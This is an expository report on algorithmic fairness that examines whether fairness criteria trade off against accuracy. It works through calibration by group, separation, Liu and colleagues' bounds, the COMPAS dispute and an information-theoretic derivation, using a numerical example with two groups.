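# Do fairness constraints necessarily cost accuracy? The implicit fairness of unconstrained learning

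## What do accuracy and group fairness mean for a predictive model?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether predictive models treat people, and groups of people, fairly. Much of it concerns models that help officials or firms decide who gets a loan, a job or a prison sentence. A fairness constraint is a condition that a developer imposes on such a model in addition to the usual aim of predicting well, for instance that it select men and women at the same rate. Such constraints have a reputation for reducing accuracy, and there is an obvious reason to expect this, since they leave the developer fewer models to choose from. But Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that a model trained only to predict well tends, under certain conditions, to satisfy one well-known fairness criterion. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is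 and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, inferred from this that the criterion involves no trade-off with accuracy, while every criterion incompatible with it necessarily does. This section defines the terms needed to test that inference.

### Scores, losses and thresholds

The models discussed here predict a yes-or-no outcome Y, such as whether a borrower repays (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). A model uses the features X, which are the data the developer has about a person, to compute a score f(X) between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that Y = 1. The group attribute A records the characteristic by which people are to be compared, such as race or sex. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1.

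Statisticians call Y = 1 the "positive" outcome whether or not it is desirable. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, lists this as a frequent source of confusion. Repaying a loan and committing a crime can both be "positive" outcomes, so a false positive may benefit a loan applicant but harm someone being assessed for crime risk. The chapter also notes that classification assumes the prediction does not change the outcome. This assumption fails when a school flags a student as likely to drop out and then helps that student.

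A loss function measures how far a score is from the actual outcome. Under the square loss, (f(X) − Y)², a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 when the outcome occurs and 0.81 when it does not. The logistic loss, −(Y log f(X) + (1 − Y) log(1 − f(X))), grows without limit as a score approaches certainty in the wrong outcome. Unconstrained learning means choosing the model with the lowest average loss from the developer's chosen family of models, with no fairness condition. No score based on the features and the group can have a lower expected loss than the Bayes score P(Y = 1 | X, *A*), which is the true probability of the outcome given that information. Even the Bayes score can still make errors, because people with identical features can have different outcomes. A model's risk is its expected loss, and its excess risk is its risk minus that of the Bayes score.

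The usual way to turn a score into a decision, such as whether a bank should lend, is to set a threshold and select everyone whose score is above it. Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of decisions that match the outcome. If the score equals the true probability of repayment, a threshold of 1/2 maximises accuracy, because a guess of "yes" is right more often than a guess of "no" when that probability is above one half.

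Accuracy is a limited measure of a model's usefulness. A model that predicts that no one will have a fatal traffic accident in the coming year is nearly always right, but it is useless for assessing anyone's risk. Accuracy also weights both kinds of mistake equally, which few decision-makers do. *Classification* gives the example of a lender who loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. A loan then has a positive expected profit only if the probability of repayment p satisfies p > 6(1 − p), or p > 6/7 (about 0.86).

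### An example with three levels of risk

In this example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. Each person's true risk, which is simply the probability that Y = 1, is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The model's score equals that risk, so it is already the Bayes score. The groups differ only in how many people have each level of risk. The lower half of the table shows the results when a decision-maker selects everyone with a score above 0.5.

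| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk 0.1 | 200 | 600 |
| People at risk 0.6 | 300 | 300 |
| People at risk 0.9 | 500 | 100 |
| Base rate | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Selection rate | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| False positive rate | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.81 |

In group A the rule selects 800 of the 1,000 people. The outcome occurs for 630 of those selected (180 of the 300 at risk 0.6 and 450 of the 500 at 0.9) and for 20 of the 200 not selected. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the rule selects, here 630 out of 650. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome whom it selects, here 170 out of 350. In group B the true positive rate is 270 out of 330 and the false positive rate is 130 out of 670.

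The rule makes 190 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is 81% in both. No other rule based on the same information can be more accurate. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the groups differ in the kinds of mistakes they have. Group A has 170 undeserved selections and 20 undeserved rejections, while group B has 130 undeserved selections and 60 undeserved rejections.

The square loss of the score is 0.135 in each group. A model that gave all 2,000 people the overall base rate of 0.49 would have a loss of 0.25, so its excess risk would be about 0.115. The lender with the six-to-one costs would select only people with a score of 0.9, who make up half of group A and a tenth of group B. That rule matches the outcome only 75% of the time, but it is still the better rule for this lender.

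### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical fairness criteria, and *Classification* sorts most of them into three families. Each family is defined by a statistical independence condition, written with the symbol ⊥. "U ⊥ V | W" means that once W is known, V carries no further information about U.

Independence, written f(X) ⊥ *A*, requires scores to have the same distribution in every group. For decisions, this means equal selection rates and is usually called demographic parity. The example fails this condition because its selection rates are 0.80 and 0.40. It also fails the looser "80 percent rule" from American discussions of discrimination law, under which the lower selection rate should be at least four fifths of the higher. Supporters of independence argue that all groups have an equal claim to what the decision-maker allocates. Hardt,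 Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a firm can meet the condition by choosing qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match. Second, where base rates differ, the condition rules out even a perfect predictor, which in the example would select 650 people from group A and 330 from group B.

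Hardt and colleagues proposed separation, f(X) ⊥ *A* | Y, which they called equalized odds. It requires scores or decisions to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. For decisions, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A perfect predictor always satisfies it. They also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. If the example is about loans, the model denies loans to 3% of the people in group A who would have repaid and 18% of those in group B, so it fails both versions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gave a version for scores that compares the groups' averages among people with the same outcome. In the example, the mean score among people for whom the outcome occurs is 0.79 in group A and 0.59 in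 group B; among the rest, it is 0.39 and 0.20. Separation is usually defended on the grounds that it shows who is harmed by a model's errors.

Sufficiency, written Y ⊥ *A* | f(X), reverses the roles of score and outcome. Once the score is known, group membership gives no further information about the outcome. The example satisfies sufficiency by construction, since in either group, the outcome occurs for 60% of the people with a score of 0.6. Liu and colleagues connected this criterion to unconstrained learning. In the 1960s, the psychometrician T. Anne Cleary had already examined whether college admission tests predicted grades in the same way for black and white students. Cleary's criterion, which concerns regression lines, follows from sufficiency.

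### Three properties that share their names

Calibration by group is slightly stronger than sufficiency. It requires that P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s, *A* = a) = s for every score s and every group a. As Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Fairness and Calibration*, if 100 people in a group have a score of 0.6, about 60 of them should belong to the positive class. Practitioners care about this, they write, because if a given score stood for different probabilities among black and white defendants, a judge would have a reason to take race into account when reading it.

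Relabelling the three scores in the example as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 in both groups would preserve sufficiency, because the new labels separate people exactly as the old ones did, but it would break calibration. Replacing each label with the outcome rate among the people who have it would restore calibration, because sufficiency guarantees that this rate is the same in every group. Calibration across the whole population is a weaker property than calibration by group. A model that gives everyone 0.49 is calibrated across the population, although 0.49 is far too low for group A and far too high for group B. Calibration by group doesn't guarantee that a model is informative. A score of 0.65 for everyone in group A and 0.33 for everyone in group B is perfectly calibrated by group, and Liu and colleagues call this sort of score pathological.

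Predictive parity applies sufficiency to yes-or-no decisions. It requires that the share of selected people for whom the outcome occurs (the positive predictive value) be equal across groups, and that the same share among people not selected (the false omission rate) also be equal. A score can be calibrated by group even if the decisions based on it lack predictive parity, as in the example.

The literature uses these names inconsistently. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses "calibration" to mean sufficiency and "predictive parity" to mean only equal positive predictive values. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, also require equal false omission rates for predictive parity, as this report does. Tang and colleagues treat predictive parity and calibration as the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic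 Fairness* applies "predictive parity" to scores, and it defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged rather than of the people without the outcome. In group A, that rate would be 170 out of 800 instead of 170 out of 350.

The best-known dispute over these distinctions concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, without using race as an input. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years, counting every score above 4 as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend had a higher-risk score, against 23% of the white defendants who did not, while 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of black reoffenders had a low score. The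 vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), replied that its scores were equally predictive in both groups, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objected that the journalists had not accounted for different base rates. The data supported each side by its own criterion. In ProPublica's table, 63% of black and 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores did reoffend. Chouldechova, using the same data, found the scores roughly sufficient but the error rates far apart, which was unavoidable with base rates of 51% and 39%. A later re-analysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled the data. The mistake inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1% and distorted the predictive values, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its accusation.

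### Changing the thresholds instead of the model

To make a model meet a fairness criterion it fails, a developer can change the data, change the training, or keep the trained score and change only the decisions based on it, which is called post-processing. In Hardt and colleagues' version, the final decision depends only on the score, the person's group and, if necessary, a random draw. This method needs no retraining and no access to the features, so it works even on a model whose inner workings are secret. But developers need data on scores, groups and outcomes for the same people to work out the decision rule.

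Suppose a decision-maker in the example equalizes selection rates by selecting half of each group. In group A, they select the 500 people who score 0.9. In group B, only 400 people score 0.6 or 0.9, so they select all 400 and draw another 100 by lot from the 600 who score 0.1. A person who scores 0.6 is therefore selected in group B but not in group A. The common objection to this method is that it openly uses group membership.

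Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing the Bayes score yields the best decisions that any rule satisfying separation can achieve, so any loss in that case comes from the criterion itself. The guarantee doesn't hold for a score that falls short of the Bayes score, and part of the measured loss may then come from the method rather than the criterion.

### What the question has to specify

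The claim that fairness reduces accuracy therefore can't be checked until we specify the fairness criterion, the measure of performance and the population. In the example, requiring sufficiency of the score doesn't reduce accuracy, because the best possible score already has it, but equalizing selection rates would mean changing decisions that were the best available. The measure matters because a lender who moved the threshold from 0.5 to 6/7 would lose six points of accuracy but make more money. The population matters because a rule that lowers accuracy by four points in group B alone lowers it by two points over the 2,000 people of the example, and by less than half a point in a town where one person in ten belongs to group B. The records from which a model learns may also describe a different population from the one it will serve, or describe the right one inaccurately, as the Broward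 County data did.

The question is whether the best model that satisfies a given fairness criterion is less accurate than the best model chosen without that constraint, for a given population and measure of accuracy.

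## Why does training for accuracy alone tend towards calibration by group?

Suppose that, among people a model gives a score of 0.6, the outcome occurs for 70% of the men and 50% of the women. Changing the men's score to 0.7 and the women's to 0.5 would lower each person's expected squared loss by 0.01, the square of the 0.1 error removed. A developer who cares only about accurate prediction therefore has a reason to correct failures of calibration by group.

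Liu and colleagues proved that a score's distance from calibration by group is at most a multiple of the square root of its excess risk, so a score that predicts almost as well as the Bayes score must be close to calibrated. In the June 2019 version, they concluded that calibration by group is often "a byproduct of unconstrained machine learning" and not something a developer has to enforce.

### Measuring the distance from calibration

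The theorem uses two measures, both of them averages over the whole population (written E). The sufficiency gap compares the outcome rate among everyone with a given score to the outcome rate among people with that score in one group:

E[ |P(Y = 1 | f(X)) − P(Y = 1 | f(X), *A*)| ]

The calibration gap compares the score itself to the outcome rate in the group:

E[ |f(X) − P(Y = 1 | f(X), *A*)| ]

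In the example with 1,000 people in each of two groups, a model that gives everyone the overall base rate of 0.49 has a sufficiency gap and a calibration gap of 0.16 each, because the groups' true rates are 0.65 and 0.33. The relabelled scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 have no sufficiency gap but a calibration gap of 0.13.

### The main bound

For any score and any group attribute, Liu and colleagues proved that

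sufficiency gap and calibration gap ≤ 4 √(excess risk / κ)

It makes no difference how the developer obtained the score, or whether the training data recorded the group. The constant κ depends on the loss function and is defined so that moving a score a distance d from the true probability raises the expected loss by at least κd². Under the square loss the increase is exactly d², so κ = 1. For the logistic loss, Liu and colleagues give κ = 2/log 2, or about 2.9. This is correct for logarithms to base 2, but with natural logarithms κ is 2.

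A loss that simply counts mistakes has no such constant. In the example, scoring people at risk 0.1 as 0 and everyone else as 1 gives the most accurate decisions possible, but the scores are badly calibrated. The theorem therefore applies to training that aims at accurate probabilities, which the square and logistic losses reward.

For the bound to guarantee that neither gap exceeds 0.05 under the square loss, the excess risk has to be below 0.00016, in a population where even the Bayes score has a loss of 0.135. Much of this strictness comes from the factor of 4, which a short proof avoids for the square loss.

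### A proof for the square loss

Let b be the Bayes score, and let r be the outcome rate among people who share both a score and a group.

The proof begins by rewriting the excess risk. The error f − Y is the sum of f − b and b − Y. Squaring that sum gives (f − b)², (b − Y)² and a product term, 2(f − b)(b − Y). The product term averages to zero, because among people with the same features and group, f and b are fixed and Y averages b. What remains is

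E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − b)²] + E[(b − Y)²]

The last term is the risk of the Bayes score, so the excess risk is E[(f − b)²], the mean squared distance between the score and the Bayes score.

Among people with the same score f in the same group, the outcome rate r is the average of their true probabilities b. Since they all have the same f, r − f is the average of b − f among them. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares (a case of Jensen's inequality), so E[(r − f)²] is at most E[(b − f)²], which is the excess risk. The calibration gap is the mean of |r − f|, which is at most the square root of E[(r − f)²], and so at most the square root of the excess risk.

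For sufficiency, let m be the outcome rate among everyone with a given score, which is the average of r over those people. The average of a set of values is the number with the smallest mean squared distance from them. So m is at least as close to r as the score f is, and the sufficiency gap is also at most the square root of the excess risk.

Liu and colleagues also get a constant of 1 for the calibration gap. Their constant for the sufficiency gap is 4 because their proof is less direct. It compares each outcome rate under the learned score with the corresponding rate under the Bayes score and adds up the discrepancies. The proof extends to other Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes the logistic loss. For these losses, the excess risk is at least κ times the mean squared distance from the Bayes score, and the rest of the argument still applies.

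To see the size of these quantities, suppose a developer in the example can't distinguish people at risk 0.6 from people at risk 0.9, and gives them all a score of 0.75. These 1,200 people's scores are each off by 0.15, so the excess risk over all 2,000 people is 0.0135, and its square root is 0.116. Among people with a score of 0.75, the outcome rate is 0.79 in group A and 0.68 in group B. Both gaps are 0.03, well below 0.116.

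The gaps are so much smaller than the bound because most of the excess risk comes from lost detail, which need not affect calibration. For the same reason, the theorem has no converse, and a score can be calibrated by group without having low excess risk. The score that gives everyone their group's base rate has no gap of either kind, yet its excess risk in the example is 0.089, far more than the coarser model's.

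### The weaker guarantee for small groups

An average over the population can hide a large error in a small group. For a group that makes up a share p of the population, Liu and colleagues state the bound as

gap within the group ≤ 2 √(excess risk / (p κ))

The proof in the paper's appendix gives a factor of 4 for sufficiency, but the shorter argument above gives a factor of 1, so the stated bound holds.

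Suppose a group is 1% of the population, and a model is perfect for everyone else but gives every member of this group a score that is 0.2 too high. The excess risk is 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, which a developer watching the overall loss would probably never notice. The calibration gap within the group is 0.2, which equals the bound of √(0.0004/0.01) with a constant of 1, so no tighter general bound is possible for this group. For the same excess risk, the guarantee for a 1% group is about seven times weaker than for a group that is half the population.

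### Where excess risk comes from

The theorem is useful only if excess risk is small, which depends on the data and the model. Under the square loss, Liu and colleagues split excess risk into estimation error, error from the limits of the model class, and error from group information missing from the features.

Estimation error is the difference in risk between the trained model and the best model in the developer's chosen family. It arises because the sample is finite, and it normally shrinks as the sample grows. The limits of the model class account for the difference in risk between that best model and P(Y = 1 | X), the best possible score that uses the features alone. This difference is large for a linear model if the true pattern is strongly curved, and a more flexible family can reduce it.

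More data and more flexible models can't supply group information that the features lack. The excess risk from this missing information is the variance of the Bayes score across groups among people with identical features. Suppose the developer in the example has no features, so the best available score is 0.49 for everyone. A score that used the group would be 0.65 for one group and 0.33 for the other, each 0.16 away from 0.49. The missing information therefore adds 0.16² = 0.0256 to the excess risk, and the square root of that is 0.16, the size of the gap in each group.

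Even when the features don't include the group, this part is zero if they reveal it indirectly, or if the group has no further bearing on the outcome among people with the same features, as in the original example with three levels of risk. Indirect evidence of group membership is common in large datasets. *Classification* explains that many features, such as visits to particular websites, can together predict gender accurately even if each correlates only slightly with it, and cites a study that predicted gender from photographs of the retina. If a developer deletes the group attribute from such data, training will tend to produce nearly the same model from the remaining features. The chapter adds that calibration by group generally fails when the group can't be detected from the features.

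Liu and colleagues also show that when the features carry only some of the relevant group information, the sufficiency gap of the best features-only score is at most √(2 log 2 · I(Y; A | X)). Here I(Y; A | X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the group adds to the prediction of the outcome once the features are known. For a continuous attribute such as age, they show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the features predict the attribute less precisely, provided the best score doesn't change abruptly with the attribute.

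Together, these results give three conditions under which ordinary training should come close to calibration by group: the family of models is rich enough, there is enough data, and the group can be roughly predicted from the features. Later studies have found cases where one or another of these conditions fails.

### Why the square root is necessary

The bound depends on the square root of the excess risk, which makes it considerably weaker for good models. With an excess risk of 0.0001, the gap can be on the order of 0.01, a hundred times larger. Liu and colleagues constructed a family of learning problems to show that a sharper analysis could not remove the square root.

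In this construction, each person's features are a random point on a circle. The probability of the outcome rises steadily from 1/4 at one end of some diameter to 3/4 at the other, and the learner has to find the direction of that diameter from n examples. Another line through the centre divides the circle into two groups. A person's features therefore determine their group, and the learner's family of models includes the Bayes score, so estimation error is the only source of excess risk.

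No method can reliably find the direction to within an angle much smaller than 1/√n. The sufficiency gap is proportional to the sine of the angular error, so with constant probability it is at least of order 1/√n. Excess risk depends on the squared distance from the Bayes score, and ordinary least-squares training reduces it to order 1/n. The gap is then of the same order as the square root of the excess risk. No general bound can therefore make the gap proportional to the excess risk itself, because the gap here would then have to be of order 1/n.

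The lower bound on the gap holds for every learning method that produces a score from this linear family, so in the worst case no such method could do substantially better than unconstrained learning, even if it were designed for calibration. But the result is about how fast gaps shrink, and the gaps themselves can be tiny. With 10,000 examples, the explicit version of the theorem guarantees a sufficiency gap above about 0.0008 with a probability of at least one in eight.

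For small groups, Liu and colleagues place two such circles side by side and assign a share p of the population to one of them. A learner with n examples gets only about pn from that circle, and examples from the other circle don't help it find the direction. The gap within a group in that circle is at least of order 1/√(pn), although the overall excess risk is still of order 1/n. With 10,000 examples and a share of 1%, the bound on the gap is ten times the rate for the population as a whole, 1/√n. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to many groups at once. It defines the number of examples a learner needs as a worst case over all distributions and all families of groups up to a given size.

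### Models that are far from the Bayes score

The theorem of Liu and colleagues is informative only for models close to the Bayes score. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) objected that developers can't expect their model families to contain a model that close. They also pointed out that the logistic regression with the lowest expected loss need not be calibrated even over the whole population, let alone by group.

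They offered a different explanation of why loss minimisation leads to calibration, based on multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration across a large collection of groups. The groups here are all those that a neural network with k nodes can pick out. For a chosen tolerance α, they proved that any network of size n whose square loss is within ε of the lowest possible at that size is multicalibrated to within √(α + ε), except for at most (k + 2)/α values of n. This holds even if the network's loss is far above that of the Bayes score.

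The proof shows that if a network violates the calibration condition for some group, adding a small correction for that group lowers its loss by more than α + ε. The corrected network is only slightly larger, by roughly the k nodes that identify the group. So a miscalibrated network can be near the best of its size only if the lowest achievable loss drops by more than α when networks get slightly larger. That can't happen often, because the lowest achievable loss starts no higher than 1, never falls below 0 and never rises as networks grow.

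With k = 10 and α = 0.01, there are at most 1,200 exceptional sizes, and the tolerance is about 0.1. The tolerance applies to a group's average error multiplied by its share of the population, so a tolerance of 0.1 guarantees nothing for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 would limit that group's average error to 0.1, but it would also raise the maximum number of exceptional sizes to 120,000.

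Błasiok and colleagues warned against concluding that training neural networks automatically produces fairness. Their theorem covers a network that minimises the true expected loss, and they did not analyse finite samples or any actual training algorithm. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) similarly criticises the result for being non-constructive and for assuming a solution to an intractable optimisation problem. The theorem still weakens the objection that calibration by group is plausible only for nearly perfect models.

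### The same accuracy produces a separation gap

A score close to the Bayes score also inherits that score's failure to satisfy separation. Liu and colleagues define the separation gap by comparing people with the same outcome: it is the average absolute difference between the mean score in a person's group and the mean score across all groups. They proved that

separation gap ≥ noise level × base-rate variation − 2 √(excess risk / κ)

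The noise level is the share of the outcome's variance that remains once the features and the group are known. It is 0 if the features and the group fully determine the outcome and 1 if they don't help predict it. Base-rate variation is the average distance between the base rate of a person's group and the overall base rate.

In the example, the outcome has a variance of 0.49 × 0.51, or 0.25, and the Bayes score leaves 0.135 of it unexplained, so the noise level is 0.54. The base rates of 0.65 and 0.33 are each 0.16 from the overall rate. The bound for the true score, which has no excess risk, is therefore 0.54 × 0.16 = 0.086. The true score meets it exactly:

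| | Mean score in group | Mean score in both groups | Share of population | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, outcome occurs | 0.792 | 0.724 | 0.325 | 0.022 |
| Group B, outcome occurs | 0.591 | 0.724 | 0.165 | 0.022 |
| Group A, outcome does not occur | 0.386 | 0.265 | 0.175 | 0.021 |
| Group B, outcome does not occur | 0.201 | 0.265 | 0.335 | 0.021 |

The proof starts from formulas for these means. Among members of a group for whom the outcome occurs, people with high true risks are over-represented in proportion to their risk, so the mean score among these members is the group's average squared score divided by its base rate. In group A this is 0.515/0.65 = 0.792. A similar formula gives the mean among the rest. When Liu and colleagues combine the two formulas using the triangle inequality, each group's average squared score cancels out, leaving only the noise level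 and the base rates. The inequality is exact when a group's mean score is on the same side of the overall mean for both outcomes, as it is here, with group A above and group B below. The final term in the bound allows for the distance between a learned score and the Bayes score.

Earlier impossibility results showed that calibration by group and separation can't both hold exactly unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The new bound gives the size of the violation and implies a minimum excess risk for any score with no separation gap. In the example, that minimum is (0.086/2)², or about 0.0019, on top of the Bayes score's loss of 0.135. This lower limit applies to the score's square loss, not to the accuracy of decisions.

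For independence, the corresponding bound is the base-rate variation minus the same error term, so it does not depend on the noise level. The true score in the example has an independence gap of 0.16, measured by the difference between each group's mean score and the overall mean.

Liu and colleagues prove that the minimum possible violation of separation and independence rises as a score's excess risk falls. Their summary is a little stronger, since it says that the violation itself rises. An inaccurate score may already have a larger violation than the Bayes score, and better training could then reduce it.

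### Experiments on income and reoffending

In 2018–19, Liu and colleagues ran experiments on two datasets, training a logistic regression on 80% of the records in each. Adult, a standard benchmark, has 14 features for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The Broward County data have seven features for 7,214 people arrested in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict reoffending within two years. These data come from ProPublica's and contain the mistake that inflated the rate of reoffending.

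Liu and colleagues divided the scores on the Adult dataset into ten bands and compared outcome rates by gender and by race. The model that used all the features was close to calibrated for every group. Removing the group attribute made calibration only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every band. The intervals also overlapped in most or all bands when they compared people by age, education, type of employer, working hours, or race and gender combined. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because intervals can overlap despite moderate differences when a band contains few members of a group.

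The fit with gender and race included is partly to be expected. When a logistic regression has an indicator for each group and no regularisation, minimising the loss makes the average score in each group equal that group's base rate in the training data. This doesn't guarantee calibration at every level of the score, which is a stronger property.

Liu and colleagues tested the theorem indirectly, by changing things that should affect the excess risk. The excess risk itself can't be calculated on real data because the Bayes score is unknown. As they increased the number of training examples on Adult, the logistic loss and the sufficiency gap both fell, and the sufficiency gap for race approached zero, but the separation gap did not fall. Giving the model fewer features raised both the loss and the sufficiency gap, as did stronger L1 regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small.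 Each result was an average over ten random draws of the training data, and all were in the direction one would expect from the theorem.

The Broward results were noisier. Scores were largely calibrated by gender, race and age, except in score bands with too few people to judge. With more training examples, the sufficiency gap for race shrank, while the separation gap settled at about 0.05. The sufficiency gap for gender stayed at about 0.03. Some of this gap may be sampling error, because the test set had only about 1,440 people, split by gender and into eight score bands. Random variation inflates the gap because it is measured with absolute differences, which can't cancel out.

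Both datasets are small by current standards, and logistic regression is a simple model. *Classification* reports a similar result for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicted income from US Census Bureau survey data for California, Texas and Florida. With no fairness constraint, its scores were close to calibrated on test data for men, women and each of the three largest racial groups.

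## What does the information bottleneck argument show?

Liu and colleagues derived approximate calibration by group from the loss a model minimises. Tang and colleagues instead argue from information theory, treating a prediction as a summary of everything the developer knows about a person. Their survey gives the argument in one paragraph without a derivation, but most of the steps follow from standard results.

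### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it is

H(Y) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a toss whose outcome is certain has none. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The mutual information I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is therefore the uncertainty about Y that knowing X removes.

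The conditional mutual information I(Y; *A* | f), or H(Y | f) − H(Y | f, *A*), is how much information group membership *A* adds about the outcome Y once the score f is known. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the score satisfies sufficiency, so it is a natural measure of how far a score is from sufficiency.

In the example with two groups of 1,000 people and risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the overall base rate is 0.49, so the outcome has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit. Knowing each person's risk reduces the uncertainty to 0.62 bits, so it provides 0.38 bits of information about the outcome. Knowing only the person's group provides 0.075 bits, and the group adds no information if the risk is already known.

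### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to compress a signal while keeping its relevant information. A transcript of speech, for example, has far less entropy than the sound but preserves the words. What counts as relevant depends on the purpose, so they defined relevance as information about a second variable. A good summary is short but still informative about that variable.

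For a predictive model, the signal is the person's features and group, and the relevant variable is the outcome. The method then chooses the summary T that minimises

I(T; X, *A*) − β I(T; Y)

The first term measures how much detail about the person the summary retains, and the second measures how much the summary reveals about the outcome. β sets the balance between them. When β is 0, only compression counts, and everyone gets the same summary. As β grows without limit, the summary becomes as detailed as the data allow. No summary can contain more information about the outcome than the features and group do.

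Tishby and colleagues also found the form of the solution. The probability that a person gets summary t is proportional to p(t) exp(−βD), where p(t) is the share of people who get t. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcome probabilities for people with the same data and those for everyone with summary t. For a yes-or-no outcome with probabilities q and p, this divergence is

D(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

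The Kullback-Leibler divergence equals the extra expected logistic loss from predicting p when the true probability is q. People with similar risks therefore tend to share a summary, however much they differ in other ways.

### The argument of Tang, Zhang and Zhang

Set out as steps, the argument in the survey runs as follows:

1. By the information bottleneck principle, a prediction should capture as much as possible of what the features and the group reveal about the outcome.
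2. Once the prediction has captured all of this, group membership has nothing to add, so Y ⊥ *A* given the prediction. This is how Tang and colleagues define predictive parity.
3. Unconstrained training can therefore produce predictive parity as a by-product, and there is no trade-off between the two.
4. Any criterion incompatible with predictive parity must therefore involve a trade-off with accuracy.

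Tang and colleagues word their conclusion more firmly than the claims leading to it. They write that the principle "aligns with" the independence condition and that unconstrained optimisation "can have" predictive parity as a by-product, but they conclude that incompatible criteria will "necessarily" involve trade-offs.

The second step follows from the first if the prediction captures everything. No trained model does, so the argument also needs a result showing that when a model captures nearly everything, group membership can add little to its prediction.

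### A derivation from the logistic loss

Let f be any score computed from the features and, if available, group membership. Let m be the outcome rate among everyone with a given score, and r the outcome rate among members of one group with that score.

The first step is to split up the expected logistic loss. Among people with the same score, the average loss is the entropy of an outcome with probability m, plus the penalty D(m‖f) for predicting f instead of m. Averaged over the population, this gives H(Y | f) + E[D(m‖f)]. The Bayes score has a loss of H(Y | X, *A*). Subtracting it leaves

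excess log loss = E[D(m‖f)] + I(Y; X, *A* | f)

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves a general version of this identity. The first term measures miscalibration across the whole population. The second measures the information about the outcome that the developer had but that was lost in the score.

The chain rule of information theory then divides the lost information in two:

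I(Y; X, *A* | f) = I(Y; *A* | f) + I(Y; X | f, *A*)

The last term is what the features would still add for someone who knew both the score and the group. None of these quantities can be negative, so

I(Y; *A* | f) ≤ excess log loss

If a model's log loss is within 0.01 bits of the best possible, knowing the group as well as the score can add at most 0.01 bits of information about the outcome.

To turn bits into differences between outcome rates, we can use Pinsker's inequality, which Liu and colleagues used to find their constant κ for the logistic loss. Measured in bits, D(r‖m) is at least (2/ln 2)(r − m)². The average of D(r‖m) is I(Y; *A* | f), and the sufficiency gap is the average of |r − m|. By Jensen's inequality, therefore,

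sufficiency gap ≤ √(0.35 × I(Y; *A* | f)) ≤ √(0.35 × excess log loss)

where 0.35 is (ln 2)/2, rounded. The same bound holds for the calibration gap, because E[D(m‖f)] and I(Y; *A* | f) add up to the average of D(r‖f). Excess loss appears under a square root here, as it does in the squared-loss theorem, and the constant is a quarter of the one in Liu and colleagues' general bound. For the best score that uses the features alone, the excess log loss is I(Y; *A* | X), which gives half the bound they state for that case.

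### The derivation applied to the example

When the developer gives everyone whose risk is 0.6 or 0.9 a score of 0.75, as before, the log loss rises from 0.620 to 0.674 bits, an increase of about 0.055. This increase comes entirely from lost information, because the score is still calibrated, with the outcome occurring for 75% of these people.

Only about 0.006 of the 0.055 bits concern the group, and the rest concern individuals within each group. The excess loss guarantees a sufficiency gap of at most 0.14, and the 0.006 bits of group information give a tighter bound of 0.05. The actual gap is 0.03.

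If the developer replaced the score of 0.75 with each group's actual outcome rate, 0.79 in group A and 0.68 in group B, the score would satisfy sufficiency, and the log loss would fall by exactly those 0.006 bits. Whenever a score fails sufficiency, a developer who may use group membership can lower the log loss in this way.

The developer can also measure this opportunity, even though the excess loss itself is unknown. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, showed how to find a lower bound on the grouping loss, which is the part of the excess loss that comes from people with different true risks sharing a score. Their method divides people with the same score into regions by their features and compares outcome rates between the regions. Dividing them by group instead gives I(Y; A | f), which the developer can estimate from only scores, groups and outcomes.

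Perez-Lebel and colleagues also proved that sorting scores into bands inflates the grouping loss. Banding can inflate the sufficiency gap too. The original score in the example has no gap, but an auditor who put 0.6 and 0.9 into one band would find the gap of 0.03.

### Compression works against sufficiency

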